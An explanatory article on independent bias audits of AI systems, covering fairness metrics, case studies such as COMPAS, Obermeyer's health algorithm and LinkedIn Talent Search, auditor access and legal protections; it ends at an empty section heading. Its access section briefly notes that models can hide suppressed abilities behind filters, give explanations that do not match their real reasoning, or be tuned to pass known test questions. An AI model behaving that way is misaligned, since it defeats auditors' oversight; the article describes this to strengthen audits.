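# Third-party audits for bias in AI systems, and how to track new biases after deployment

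## What a third-party bias audit is

A third-party bias audit examines whether an AI system treats groups of people unequally or demeans them. The auditor is independent of both the organisation that builds the system (the developer) and the organisation that uses it on people (the deployer), such as an employer that buys software to sort job applications. The auditor may be a university researcher, a journalist, a campaigning group, a specialist firm or a public agency. The audit concerns protected groups, meaning people who share a characteristic, such as race, sex, age or disability, on which the law forbids discrimination.

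*Auditing AI* (Aidinoff, Armstrong and colleagues, 2026) defines "audit" more broadly, as a rigorous check of an AI system against the claims, expectations or standards that apply to it. An audit in this sense could also test a system for accuracy or privacy. A bias audit uses a norm of equal treatment as its standard, and Diakopoulos (2026), in *Auditing AI Behavior*, points out that the choice of norm guides the choice of what to measure. He also warns against expecting too much from an audit, because it produces information that somebody else has to act on.

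### Who does the auditing

In a first-party audit, a company examines its own system. The company has better access to the system than anyone else and more to lose from a bad result. Diakopoulos thinks the audit's value depends on how much power and independence the auditing unit has inside the firm. He would rather call it an evaluation when the product team checks its own work. In a second-party audit, the company hires an outsider under contract. In a third-party audit, the auditor answers to neither the developer nor the deployer.

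An outside auditor works for a different firm, but her independence is in doubt when the company she audits chooses her, pays her and can decline to hire her again. Financial auditors have long worked under this arrangement, and investors rely on their results because strict rules surround the payment. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024) applies the same reasoning to AI. It defines an auditor as independent if she has no contract with the audited company, or if the company pays her audit fee and rigorous safeguards protect against conflicts of interest. These safeguards could include a ban on selling the client other services, legal liability for false assurance, and selection of the auditor by government. If a hired outsider works without rigorous safeguards, the paper classes the result as self-assessment, along with the company's own checks.

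A paid auditor falls somewhere between a second party and a third party, and the safeguards determine how close the auditor comes to real independence. The framework's designers have performed audits under New York City's audit law, so they may have an interest in a definition that lets paid auditors count as independent.

Their paper is stricter about access, holding that tests run from outside without adequate access to the system can expose real faults but are not audits in the conventional sense. Scheffler (2026), in *Opening AI's black box*, quotes almost the opposite view from Danaé Metaxa, a computer scientist at the University of Pennsylvania and one of the eleven contributors to *Auditing AI*. Metaxa describes an audit as a way to learn how a system works without direct access to its internals, by probing it systematically and measuring its outputs. This broader definition is more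 useful for work on bias because it includes tests that no company agreed to. An audit is third-party if the auditor is independent, whatever their level of access, though that level limits what they can find.

### The model and the system around it

A model is the trained component that turns an input into an output, for example a résumé into a score. The deployed system also includes whatever surrounds the model, such as the application form, the filter that discards some applications, the cutoff score, and the recruiter who reads the applications that pass.

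Bias can enter at any of these points. Suppose a model scores equally qualified men and women alike, but the employer first filters out anyone with a year's gap in employment. Many women who took time out to raise children would never be scored. An audit of the whole system would find this bias, which an audit of the model alone would miss.

Diakopoulos separates audits of the model from audits of the application (the product in its setting) and audits of governance (the people and procedures that control it). Deployers often build on a model that another firm developed, so an auditor who wants to examine a whole system may need both companies to cooperate.

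### Two kinds of harm

Unequal allocation occurs when a system that distributes something people want gives a group less than its share. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (Ferrara, 2026) gives the example of a credit model that raises a lender's overall profit while denying loans to creditworthy minority applicants. The model's training data reflect redlining, the old practice of refusing loans to whole neighbourhoods because of who lived there.

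Representational harm comes from how a system depicts a group or leaves it out. For example, an image generator that draws a man nearly every time someone asks for a surgeon presents surgery as men's work to its users, even though it doesn't deny anyone a loan or a job.

Auditing a system's decisions requires different evidence than auditing how it portrays a group. An auditor with a lender's records can compare one group's approvals with another's. To audit a picture or a paragraph, someone must first judge what it conveys about the group, and reasonable people will sometimes disagree.

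### Selection rates and the four-fifths rule

For allocation, the usual starting point is the selection rate, the share of a group's members who receive the favourable outcome:

$$\text{selection rate} = \frac{\text{members of the group who receive the favourable outcome}}{\text{all members of the group whom the system considers}}$$

The impact ratio compares each group with whichever group does best:

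$$\text{impact ratio} = \frac{\text{the group's selection rate}}{\text{the selection rate of the most-selected group}}$$

If a résumé screener advances 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the selection rates are 0.5 for men and 0.4 for women. The women's impact ratio is 0.4 divided by 0.5, or 0.8.

The four-fifths rule is a US rule of thumb that treats an impact ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact, meaning that a selection procedure disadvantages a group. In the example, the ratio for women is exactly 0.8, so it doesn't count as evidence of adverse impact under the rule. If one fewer woman had advanced, the ratio would have been 0.78, which is below the threshold.

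In small groups, a single person matters even more. If five of ten men and four of ten women advance, the ratio is again 0.8, and one fewer woman advancing drops it to 0.6. But if 5,000 of 10,000 men and 4,500 of 10,000 women advance, the ratio is 0.9, comfortably above the threshold, even though chance is very unlikely to produce a gap of 500 people. Ferrara objects to fixed thresholds because they set off false alarms in small groups and miss real disparities in large ones.

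The impact ratio also doesn't establish whether anyone broke the law. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, the main US statute on discrimination at work, has long covered disparate impact, meaning practices that harm a group without any intent to do so. *DOJ concludes employment disparate impact rules unconstitutional* (Knappenberger, 2026) describes how such a claim has traditionally worked. The worker first shows a significant statistical disparity and identifies the specific policy that causes it. The employer may respond that the policy serves a legitimate business purpose, but the worker can still win by showing that a less discriminatory alternative exists. An impact ratio is relevant only to the first step, so an employer with a ratio of 0.7 may be within the law and one with 0.85 may be outside it.

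The rule's official standing has also weakened. Knappenberger reports that in June 2026 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel concluded that the 1978 disparate-impact guidelines of the federal Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) were unconstitutional, because they allowed for liability regardless of an employer's likely intent. On 8 December 2026 the EEOC, which enforces Title VII, voted two to one to rescind the guidelines' selection standards, including the four-fifths rule, according to TrustList's *EEOC votes to rescind the Uniform Guidelines and the four-fifths rule*. Employers can still be liable for disparate impact under Title VII. In its summary of the plan, which the National Law Review quoted before the vote, the EEOC said that other agencies' use of the guidelines would not change.

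The vote reflects a dispute about what a disparity means. The commission's chair, Andrea Lucas, argued against a related rule, dropped the same day, that had required companies to report the race and sex of their workforce. According to WGAU's *US civil rights agency drops 60-year-old requirement* (2026), an Associated Press story, she said such figures encourage people to assume that discrimination explains every gap and push employers towards illegal quotas. A former chair, Burrows (2026), argues in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* that the legal test for any screening device, human or automated, is whether it measures what the job requires. A bias audit can be useful under either view if the auditor reports a low impact ratio as a reason to investigate, not as proof of discrimination. Auditors will probably keep computing impact ratios, which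 are simple and easy to compare, but the 0.8 threshold is harder to defend without the regulator's support.

### From paired testers to legal requirements

Bias audits use a method that predates AI systems. Civil rights groups and researchers in the United States tested landlords for discrimination by sending two people, matched in income and circumstances but different in race, to ask about the same flat. Researchers tested employers the same way, with pairs of applicants and later with pairs of résumés. One pair proves little, since the landlord may have let the flat between the two visits, but a consistent difference in treatment over many pairs is hard to explain without discrimination.

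In 2014 Christian Sandvig and colleagues proposed auditing the algorithms of online platforms in the same spirit, for instance by using programs that pose as users and record what each one receives. The publisher of *Auditing AI* credits members of the group behind the book, including Sandvig, with coining the term "algorithm audit" that year. Journalists and academics took up the idea. Reporters at ProPublica analysed software that scored criminal defendants for their risk of reoffending, and the Gender Shades audit of 2018 compared how well commercial products classified faces of different skin tones. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* notes that reporters seldom call their investigations audits, though scholars routinely cite them as exemplary audits.

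Legislators later made some audits mandatory. New York City passed a law in 2021 that requires bias audits of automated hiring tools, and the European Union's Digital Services Act requires independent audits of very large online platforms. These audits draw more on financial auditing, in which an accountant comes by appointment and certifies the findings, than on unannounced testing. Much of the disagreement over whether an audit needs inside access comes from these two traditions. The laws also left many questions open. In 2024 the framework paper found no consensus on how to perform an audit, and it noted that the EU's AI Act offered no guidance on auditor independence.

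### Why one audit before launch cannot settle the matter

An audit before launch is worth having, and Diakopoulos considers it particularly necessary for high-risk or rare situations, where waiting for real cases would mean waiting for someone to get hurt. But it can only test the uses people expect. After launch, real applicants may differ from the test cases, the developer may replace the model, and the deployer may change a setting.

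Changing a setting can lower the impact ratio even if the model stays the same. The screener in the earlier example advanced 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, a ratio of 0.8. Assume that both groups' scores follow bell curves of the same width, and that the employer gets more applications and raises the cutoff until only 20 in every 100 men pass. About 14 in every 100 women then pass, and the ratio falls to about 0.7.

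Other harms take time to appear or take a form no one expected. Scheffler says an audit should uncover, among other things, harms that a system's creators did not anticipate, and nobody can write those into a test plan in advance. Audits after deployment examine what the system has done. An auditor can run them after an incident, at regular intervals or continuously.

Before testing, an auditor chooses which system and groups to examine, decides what will count as bias, and secures access and independence. She then measures disparities in the records of real decisions, tests the system with matched inputs that differ only in a person's apparent group, and checks its output for hateful or demeaning material. Once the system is in use, she watches for change, with a rule set in advance for when to raise an alarm, and searches for biases that nobody thought to test for. She must then report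 her findings and get the faults corrected, and outsiders must judge whether her audit is credible.

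## Choosing what to audit and what counts as bias

An auditor who starts by computing impact ratios has already, perhaps without noticing, accepted the system's goal, chosen which part of the process to examine, and picked one kind of inequality to count as bias. Any of these decisions can hide a disparity, however carefully she measures afterwards.

### The goal the system pursues

US health systems run programmes that give patients with complex illnesses extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. Places are expensive, so health systems use commercial software to rank patients by risk. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one widely used product at a large academic hospital, using the records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients. The hospital automatically identified patients in the top 3% of risk scores for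 its programme and asked doctors to consider anyone above the 55th percentile.

The algorithm predicted how much each patient's care would cost, on the assumption that sicker patients cost more. It did not use race as an input. Sicker patients do generally cost more, but the health system spent an average of $1,801 a year less on Black patients than on white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. The researchers suggest several reasons, including transport, work commitments, distrust of doctors and doctors' own prejudices. Because of this gap, Black patients had to be sicker than white patients to get the same score. At the threshold for automatic selection, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for white patients.

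An auditor who compared predicted costs with actual costs would have found almost nothing wrong. Among patients with the top 5% of scores, later costs averaged $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for white patients. The predictions were about equally accurate for both groups, so they reproduced the existing inequality in spending. The researchers found the bias only when they compared the scores with patients' health, measured by diagnoses, laboratory results and blood pressure readings. To find this kind of bias, an auditor needs data on what the programme is meant to achieve as well as on what the developer chose to predict.

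To estimate the effect, Obermeyer and colleagues ran a simulation that repeatedly replaced healthier white patients just above the threshold with sicker Black patients just below it, until the patients being swapped were equally healthy. The Black share of automatically selected patients rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. A real algorithm is unlikely to reach 46.5%, because the simulation used patients' actual health, which an algorithm can only estimate in advance.

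A second experiment gives a better idea of what a developer could achieve. The researchers trained three models on the same data and changed only what each one predicted. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group when the model predicted total cost, 21.0% when it predicted the cost of emergency visits and hospital stays, and 26.7% when it predicted active chronic conditions. However, the patients ranked highest by the chronic-conditions model accounted for only 12.1% of all spending, compared with 16.5% for the total-cost model, so it would be less useful to a hospital that mainly wants to find expensive patients.

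The researchers contacted the manufacturer only after finishing their analysis. The manufacturer reproduced the result on about 3.7 million patients, then worked with the researchers on a new target that combined health with cost. The new target reduced the excess illness among Black patients at a given score by 84%.

In *AI Audits Need a Power Test, Not Just a Fairness Score*, Ragnedda and Ruiu (2026) use the case to argue that an audit may certify an unequal policy if it begins after an institution has chosen its objective. They want auditors to record who chose the goal, what alternatives they considered, why the predicted quantity is a fair stand-in for the goal, and what would happen without automation. Auditors can check the stand-in against data, as Obermeyer and colleagues did, but they can't use data to decide whether a welfare office should score its applicants for suspicion at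 all.

### The boundary of the audit

In *Applied and Filtered*, Galdón-Clavell (2026) audited the job-matching service of Barcelona Activa, the city council's economic development agency. She works at Eticas.ai, a firm that sells audits, and used the firm's method. She concludes that narrow audits miss a great deal and that deployers need continuous evaluation. That conclusion would bring work to firms like hers, but she published enough detail for readers to check much of the argument.

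She divided the service into seven stages. An employer submits a vacancy (stage one), and the agency assigns it to an analyst (two). The analyst turns the employer's requirements into filters and keywords (three) and uses them to search TalentClue, a commercial recruitment platform (four), which returns candidate profiles (five). The analyst shortlists candidates (six), and the employer interviews them and decides whom to hire (seven). The data covered September 2017 to September 2022 and contained about 497,000 entries, each pairing one candidate with one vacancy.

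The totals for men and women were nearly equal. Women made up 51.5% of registered candidates and 49.8% of those hired, which works out at an impact ratio of about 0.93, and the difference was not statistically significant. An auditor who looked only at the two ends of the process would have reported no problem. But this total pools jobs with different pay and hours, and Galdón-Clavell found clear gaps when she separated them:

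| Type of vacancy | Women shortlisted | Men shortlisted | Women's rate divided by men's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salary below €15,000 | 9.53% | 9.44% | 1.01 |
| Salary €15,000–24,000 | 7.43% | 9.45% | 0.79 |
| Salary above €24,000 | 6.74% | 8.12% | 0.83 |
| Part-time | 12.12% | 11.74% | 1.03 |
| Full-time | 9.00% | 11.87% | 0.76 |

Women and men did about equally well in the low-paid and part-time vacancies, and women did worse in the rest. Some of the loss occurred at shortlisting, which the totals do not include. In real estate and architecture, women were 27.0% of the candidates matched to vacancies but only 14.6% of those shortlisted.

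The gender gap also varied with age. Among candidates aged 46 to 55, analysts shortlisted 13.3% of men and 10.4% of women, a ratio below four-fifths. The ratios for the three younger groups were 0.94, 0.87 and 0.93, so only the oldest group stands out, although Galdón-Clavell describes the gap as growing with age. People over 55 make up 15.6% of the city's labour force but were missing from the data. She could not tell whether the agency failed to reach them, its searches excluded them, or somebody had removed them from the dataset.

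The largest disparity is based on the least data. Analysts shortlisted 3.5% of non-binary candidates and 11.9% of men, but the non-binary group had only 285 entries. About ten of those entries were shortlisted, compared with the 34 expected at the men's rate. Chance alone is unlikely to explain the shortfall, but one candidate can appear in many entries, so a few people could account for most of it. Galdón-Clavell calls the result indicative, which seems right.

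The gender gap in shortlisting also narrowed, from 6.5 percentage points in 2017 to 1.3 in 2022, so auditors examining the service in those two years would have described it very differently. A change in the disparities between groups after deployment is called fairness drift. Over the same years, the overall shortlisting rate fell from about 18% to 9%. Halving both groups' rates alone would have cut the gap to about 3.3 points, so women's position relative to men's seems to have improved as well, though the data do not show why.

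Neither the agency nor Galdón-Clavell could see how TalentClue matches and ranks people. The platform lets analysts filter candidates by sex and age, but nobody records whether they do, which keywords they choose or which profiles the search leaves out. Galdón-Clavell's data also lacked candidates' qualifications and experience, which might explain some of the gaps. The agency does not systematically record what happens after it hands over a shortlist, so even the near-equal hiring totals may be incomplete. The audit's wide boundary revealed these disparities, but without records from inside each stage, she could not say how much of any disparity came from the applicant pool, the software or the analysts.

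### Three measures of fairness

Auditors who agree on the goal and the boundary can still look at the same numbers and disagree about whether they show bias. Suppose that a system flags people as likely to do something, such as commit another crime. There are three common ways to define equal treatment:

- **Equal selection rates:** the system flags the same share of each group.
- **Equal error rates:** the system makes each kind of mistake equally often in each group. The false-positive rate is the share it wrongly flags among people who would not reoffend, and the false-negative rate is the share it misses among people who would.
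- **Equal predictive value:** of the people the system flags, the same share in each group go on to reoffend.

The best-known dispute over these definitions concerns COMPAS, Northpointe's software for scoring criminal defendants from 1 to 10 on their risk of reoffending. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* compared scores from Broward County, Florida, with defendants' records over the next two years, and found that the software's mistakes tended to count against Black defendants and in favour of white ones. Among defendants who did not reoffend, 44.9% of Black defendants and 23.5% of white defendants had received a medium or high score. Among those who did reoffend, 28.0% of Black defendants and 47.7% of white defendants had received a low score.

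Northpointe's *Response to ProPublica* rejected the conclusion of racial bias on the basis of predictive value, the share of defendants with medium or high scores who reoffended. By ProPublica's own count, that share was 63% for Black defendants and 59% for white defendants, so a medium or high score meant roughly the same thing for both groups.

Both sides calculated correctly. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) showed that equal predictive value and equal error rates conflict whenever the groups have different base rates. A base rate is the share of a group who actually do what the system is trying to predict. In the Broward County data, it was 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white defendants.

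A worked example makes the conflict easier to see. Take two groups of 1,000 people with base rates of 50% and 20%. In both groups, 80% of the system's flags are right and it misses 20% of true cases:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| True cases | 500 | 200 |
| True cases the system flags | 400 | 160 |
| People the system flags wrongly | 100 | 40 |
| People who are not true cases | 500 | 800 |
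| False-positive rate | 100 ÷ 500 = 20% | 40 ÷ 800 = 5% |

If 400 correct flags are 80% of the total, the system flagged 500 people, 100 of them wrongly. An innocent person in group A is then four times as likely to be flagged as an innocent person in group B, even though the system is equally reliable in both groups by the other two standards. The selection rates also differ, at 50% for group A and 20% for group B.

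Chouldechova's formula gives the same result for any numbers:

$$\text{FPR} = \frac{p}{1-p} \times \frac{1-\text{PPV}}{\text{PPV}} \times (1-\text{FNR})$$

Here FPR is the false-positive rate, p the base rate, PPV the positive predictive value and FNR the false-negative rate. If two groups have the same PPV and FNR, only the first term can differ between them. It equals 1 for group A and 0.25 for group B, which produces the fourfold gap.

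Adjusting the system to equalize one error rate makes another unequal. Suppose a court insists on a false-positive rate of 5% in group A as well. The system can then wrongly flag only 25 people in that group, and to keep 80% of its flags right, it can flag only 100 of the 500 true cases. It would miss 80% of true cases in group A and 20% in group B. The conflict disappears if the base rates are equal or if the system never flags anyone wrongly, but neither is common.

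The formula also gives a false-positive rate for Black defendants about 1.6 times the rate for white defendants if their base rates are 51% and 39% and the two groups have equal predictive values and false-negative rates. The actual ratio for COMPAS was 1.9. The difference in base rates therefore explains much of the gap in false-positive rates, but COMPAS also missed a larger share of white reoffenders, which widened it.

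The base rates themselves are in some doubt. According to *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019), an error in assembling the data inflated the overall two-year reoffending rate from 36.2% to 45.1%. The error distorts the predictive values but has little effect on the false-positive and false-negative rates, so ProPublica's main finding still holds. A deeper problem is that ProPublica, following Northpointe's definition, counted new arrests rather than new crimes. If police watch one group more closely, its members will have a higher measured base rate for the same behaviour. Equal predictive value would then mean that the scores predict arrests equally well across groups, much as the health algorithm did with costs.

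A mathematical conflict between fairness measures does not make the resulting harm acceptable. Chouldechova points out that where a high score brings a harsher penalty, people who would not have reoffended receive that penalty more often if their group has a higher false-positive rate. It is sensible to choose which measure comes first based on what happens to the people flagged. False positives matter most when a flag leads to detention or investigation, and false negatives matter most when it leads to extra medical care. Chouldechova considers equal selection rates better suited to hiring than to sentencing, because law or policy may call for employers to hire from each group in equal proportion.

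### Who should make each choice

Amsterdam's experience with Smart Check, an algorithm for deciding which welfare applications to investigate, shows that whoever chooses the measure can determine which group appears to be treated worse. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives the results for an early version. It flagged 53% of non-Dutch applicants and 35% of Dutch ones. Among people who needed no investigation, it flagged 44% of the non-Dutch and 26% of the Dutch. Non-Dutch applicants fared worse by both measures. However, 40% of the flags on Dutch applicants were wrong, compared with 33% of those on non-Dutch applicants, so Dutch applicants fared worse by predictive value.

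City officials decided to equalise the share of each group that was wrongly flagged, to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. They adjusted the training data and largely closed that gap between Western and non-Western nationals. However, the gap in the share of flags that were wrong grew, as did the disadvantage to full-time parents, a group the city had not examined. In a live pilot in 2023, the model wrongly flagged Dutch applicants and women more often than others, and the city abandoned it.

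The scope of an audit is largely a technical matter, and the auditor should set it. A company under audit has a reason to keep the scope narrow, and outside funding can restrict it too. For example, the terms of Galdón-Clavell's grant limited her to bias and fairness. An auditor who can't examine a stage or a group should say so in the findings.

Choosing the goal and the measure of fairness means deciding who will be harmed by the system's mistakes, and an auditor has no mandate to decide that. Ferrara argues that practitioners must make this ethical trade-off explicitly, in light of the setting. For a public service, officials who answer to voters should decide before anyone sees the results. Amsterdam fell short of this standard. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) reports that elected council members learned of Smart Check only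 in March 2023, after years of work. A private deployer has to choose within the law and defend its choice. The auditor can help by checking the goal against a closer measure of need, and by reporting all the main fairness measures to show what the chosen one leaves out.

The people a system will assess should also have a say. Starting in autumn 2021, Amsterdam consulted its Participation Council, a committee of 15 benefit recipients and advocates. Its members persuaded the city to use fewer variables and to drop age. They then asked the city to stop, arguing that only about 3% of applications were fraudulent and that scoring every applicant was disproportionate. None of the fairness measures covers this objection, because a system can distribute wrongful investigations evenly and still cause far too many.

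Consultation takes time and may end in deadlock. The Participation Council withdrew after six months, the project's manager doubted that it would ever have agreed, and the city continued without it. Fifteen people also cannot represent all of the city's roughly 35,000 welfare recipients, who may disagree among themselves. Ragnedda and Ruiu want affected communities to have standing to influence a system's objectives before deployment, which would make them harder to ignore. But if that standing included a veto, it could be used to keep the existing process in place. Amsterdam's own tests had found that its caseworkers wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often than others, and the city went back to relying on caseworkers when the pilot ended.

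There is still a strong case for involving people early, because they can change a goal much more easily before a city has spent years on it. Amsterdam put the cost of Smart Check at about €500,000, plus €35,000 for the consultancy Deloitte. A deployer that consults people should ask them whether and how to build the system, give them the existing process's error rates for comparison, and publish its reasons when it overrules them.

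## Securing access and independence

After settling the scope and the standard, an auditor needs access to the working system. The company under audit usually decides how much access to give, and it can attach conditions, such as a right to approve the findings, so it makes sense to negotiate access and independence together.

### What each level of access reveals

Public outputs are what any user can see, such as search results or generated pictures. An auditor can learn from them that an image search for surgeons returns mostly men, but not whom a system turned down. The auditor also can't change one detail to see how the result changes.

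Programmed queries let an auditor control the system's inputs. She writes a script that sends the system thousands of inputs, for example the same résumé under different names, so a consistent difference in the answers must come from the names. But because she invented the inputs, she can't learn from the answers how many real applicants lose out or what recruiters do with the scores.

Decision logs record the system's inputs and decisions for real people. An auditor can use them to calculate selection rates and, if the deployer tracks what happened later, error rates. Logs leave out people who never applied, and they contain only what somebody chose to store. Barcelona's employment agency kept no record of the keywords its analysts searched for, so Galdón-Clavell could not have tested them even with a full right of access. An auditor who will need logs should ask the deployer to start keeping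 them well before the audit.

Model internals are the weights (the numbers a model learns in training) and the activations (the values it computes while handling an input). An auditor can use them to check whether a model that is not given applicants' race infers it from their postcodes and surnames. The internals do not show who applied or how staff used the model's output.

Auditors can use documents and staff accounts to learn where a bias came from, including what the model predicts, who labelled the training data, and why the cutoff is where it is. This evidence rarely proves a disparity on its own, and staff may describe the system as they designed it, which can differ from how it runs.

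More technical access isn't always more useful. To find the bias in the health algorithm, Obermeyer and colleagues needed patients' records and a description of what the algorithm predicted. The model's weights would have added little.

### Whether queries are enough

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) argues that an auditor who can only send queries to a system (black-box access) will miss too much. A system accepts far more possible inputs than anyone can try, so the auditor has to guess which ones matter. Any fault she finds is real, but if she finds none, she may have tried the wrong inputs.

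Auditors who can only query a system also can't tell which part of it produced a result. If a chatbot never produces racist jokes, the model may have learned not to write them, or it may still write them and a filter may remove them, in which case users will see any that the filter misses. A developer who knows the test questions can correct those answers without fixing the underlying fault. Asking a language model to explain a decision doesn't reliably reveal the cause either, because the reasons it gives often don't match what produced the answer.

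Casper and colleagues want auditors to have access to the model's internals ("white-box" access) and to the data, code, documents and developer's own test results ("outside-the-box" access). In one of their examples, an auditor checks whether a chatbot flatters its users' politics. If she can only query the chatbot, she has to collect conversations and look for flattery. Access to the model's activations lets her train a small classifier to tell from them whether a user has revealed conservative or liberal views. If the classifier can't, the chatbot probably isn't adjusting its answers to those views.

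The same method could test whether a résumé screener has inferred an applicant's sex. It is better at ruling out that the screener uses sex than at showing that it does, because a model can contain information it never uses in its decisions. Even when the classifier finds no sign of the applicant's sex, that may only mean the classifier was too weak, and Casper and colleagues accept that these methods are imperfect.

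White-box access also lets an auditor train the model a little further. If training on a few examples brings back hateful output, the developer had suppressed the ability without removing it. Outside-the-box access helps the auditor decide where to look. For example, knowing that an unrepresentative group of people rated the training examples suggests which social biases the model may have picked up.

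In *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, Cen and Alur (2024) argue that every auditor needs at least the ability to query the system. Queries provide evidence about the specific system under audit, work regardless of how it is built, and carry less risk than stronger access. The two papers are compatible, because access that every auditor needs may still not be enough. For audits of bias in decisions about people, the strongest case for access beyond queries seems to be for logs and documents. The case for access to weights is stronger when an auditor is looking for rare failures or for hateful output that a developer has trained a model to hide.

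### Secrecy, security and privacy

Developers worry that auditors will leak trade secrets or the model itself, which competitors could copy and criminals could misuse. Casper and colleagues reply that an auditor can study a model without taking a copy. The developer can keep the weights on its own servers and run the auditor's analyses there through a programming interface. The auditor could first develop her tests on a mock model and mock data, then submit them to run on the real ones. The interface needs careful design because some combinations of internal values would let her reconstruct the weights. Casper and colleagues therefore propose a process for developers to object to particular requests and for someone to rule on the objections.

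Auditors who need unrestricted access could work at the developer's offices, much as the International Atomic Energy Agency sends inspectors into nuclear facilities. Confidentiality contracts and professional rules already govern financial auditors who see sensitive records. Casper and colleagues add that a developer's own employees may pose a greater risk of leaks than auditors, since rival companies regularly recruit them. These points address concerns about leaked weights and code well, but a confidentiality contract can also stop an auditor from reporting discrimination. The contract should therefore list the technical secrets it protects and exempt the audit's findings.

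Privacy is a separate concern, because decision logs describe people who never agreed to an audit. *Private Map-Secure Reduce* (2025) describes a system that let outside researchers query LinkedIn's records of 70 million feed-ranking events without seeing any individual record. LinkedIn ran the queries itself and applied differential privacy, which adds random noise to each answer so nobody can tell whether a particular person is in the data.

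The researchers used the system to compare how often posts from different industries appeared, and auditors could presumably use it to compare protected groups in the same way. But noise that barely affects a total for millions of people can overwhelm a total for a few dozen, so small groups are the hardest to audit this way. LinkedIn also had a privacy budget, which limits how much the answers can reveal in total and therefore how many questions an auditor can ask.

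### Auditing LinkedIn from outside

LinkedIn Talent Search gives recruiters a ranked list of candidates for a job. *An External Fairness Evaluation of LinkedIn Talent Search* (Behzad, Devic and colleagues, 2025) audited it without LinkedIn's permission or knowledge. The full recruiting product is open only to established companies and costs thousands of dollars a year, so the researchers used Recruiter Lite at $170 a month. Recruiter Lite showed them at most 1,000 candidates per search and 2,000 a day, and hid the details of anyone too distant from the account holder's network.

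Behzad and colleagues tested LinkedIn against a published goal, so they didn't have to choose a fairness measure of their own. *Fairness-Aware Ranking in Search & Recommendation Systems* (Geyik, Ambler and Kenthapadi, 2019) describes how LinkedIn reorders search results so that each gender's share of the list, counted from the top, stays close to its share of all the candidates found. If 40% of the candidates are women, the first 25 places should include ten women and the first 50 twenty.

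Between December 2024 and May 2025, the researchers ran 78 LinkedIn searches and collected the rankings of about 26,000 candidates. Forty searches used common job titles in the New York area. The other 38 came from real job advertisements, and the researchers narrowed each one to fewer than 1,000 people so they could see the whole list. They repeated most searches on five consecutive days. Their software never opened a candidate's profile, because LinkedIn adjusts later results based on a recruiter's clicks.

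Women were under-represented among the first 25 candidates in nearly every search the researchers checked for this. The gap shrank further down the rankings and had largely gone by rank 100. It can still disadvantage women, because recruiters start at the top and may never get that far.

To compare their results with LinkedIn's, the researchers used the company's own measure:

$$\text{skew at rank } k = \ln\left(\frac{\text{group's share of the first } k \text{ candidates}}{\text{group's share of all candidates found}}\right)$$

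A skew of zero means a group has exactly its expected share, and a negative skew means it has less. LinkedIn had reported that reordering improved the average skew of the worse-off group in the top 100 from −0.259 to −0.011, or from about 77% of its expected share to 99%. In the 12 searches with the most complete data, Behzad and colleagues found a skew significantly below −0.011 at the end of each of the first four pages.

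This comparison is fragile because the researchers had to guess each candidate's gender, mostly from first names in US birth records. The guesses matched their own reading of names and photographs 95% of the time, which leaves about one wrong label in every 25 candidates. If a balanced list would have ten women in the first 25 places, counting nine gives a skew of −0.105, nearly ten times LinkedIn's figure. Random labeling errors could therefore make a balanced list look unbalanced.

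However, they would be as likely to remove a man as a woman, and women were worse off at every cutoff. The shortfall also remained after the researchers allowed for short lists that can't match a percentage exactly. The gap's consistent direction is better evidence of a real disparity than its size.

The race labels were much worse. Two researchers who each classified the same 400 people agreed with each other 82% of the time, and with the software 65.5% of the time on average. Merging everyone who wasn't white into a single category raised agreement with the software to 72%. If the remaining 28% are errors, equally common in both categories, a true gap of ten percentage points would show up as only 4.4 points. Merging also hides any case where one minority does well and another does badly.

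Behzad and colleagues then measured churn, the share of a group's members in the first day's top results who had dropped out by a later day. In the top 25 and the top 50, women's churn was about seven percentage points higher than men's. A recruiter who came back later in the week would have been less likely to find the same women than the same men. But some of the women may have dropped out because they found jobs, and Recruiter Lite doesn't show who is looking for work.

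The imbalance also jumped at ranks 25, 50 and 75, where LinkedIn's pages end. This suggests that LinkedIn makes some adjustment page by page, but the researchers couldn't confirm this without documentation. LinkedIn's spam detection and identity checks also kept them from testing causes with invented candidates. They ask LinkedIn for a query interface for auditors, technical documentation, better demographic totals, and test profiles hidden from real recruiters.

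### Legal routes to data and protection for testers

In the European Union, researchers can sometimes get data without the company's agreement. Article 40 of the Digital Services Act lets qualifying researchers collect public data from online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Since 29 October 2025, when detailed rules took effect, researchers have also been able to apply for internal data through a national regulator. They must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding and publish their results free of charge. The platform can object that a request endangers security or trade secrets, but it must suggest an alternative, and the regulator decides.

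The research must concern systemic risks in the EU, which include discrimination. A study of a large platform's job advertisements could qualify, but one of a hospital's risk scores or a bank's credit model wouldn't. A commercial audit firm would also struggle to qualify. The European Commission has enforced the right to public data. In December 2025 it fined the social network X €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers.

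American auditors have mostly won protection from prosecution rather than a right to data. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act makes it a crime to use a computer without authorisation, and researchers feared that breaking a website's terms of service might count. Christian Sandvig and other researchers sued over their plans to test job sites with fake profiles. In 2020 a federal court in Washington, D.C., ruled that breaking such terms is not a crime under the Act. The Supreme Court read the Act narrowly the following year, and in 2022 the Justice Department told prosecutors not to charge people for good-faith security research. The department defines such research as work on security flaws, so a test for bias may fall outside the policy.

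A company can still close an auditor's account or sue her for breach of contract. In 2022 a federal court found that hiQ Labs, a data company, had broken LinkedIn's user agreement by scraping profiles, and hiQ accepted a judgment of $500,000. An academic who collects data to study discrimination is a less attractive target for a lawsuit than a business that sells it, but neither the rulings nor the department's policy gives her a defence against a contract claim. A written promise from the company not to sue would protect her better, but asking for one would alert the company to the audit.

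### Who pays, who publishes and who checks the auditor

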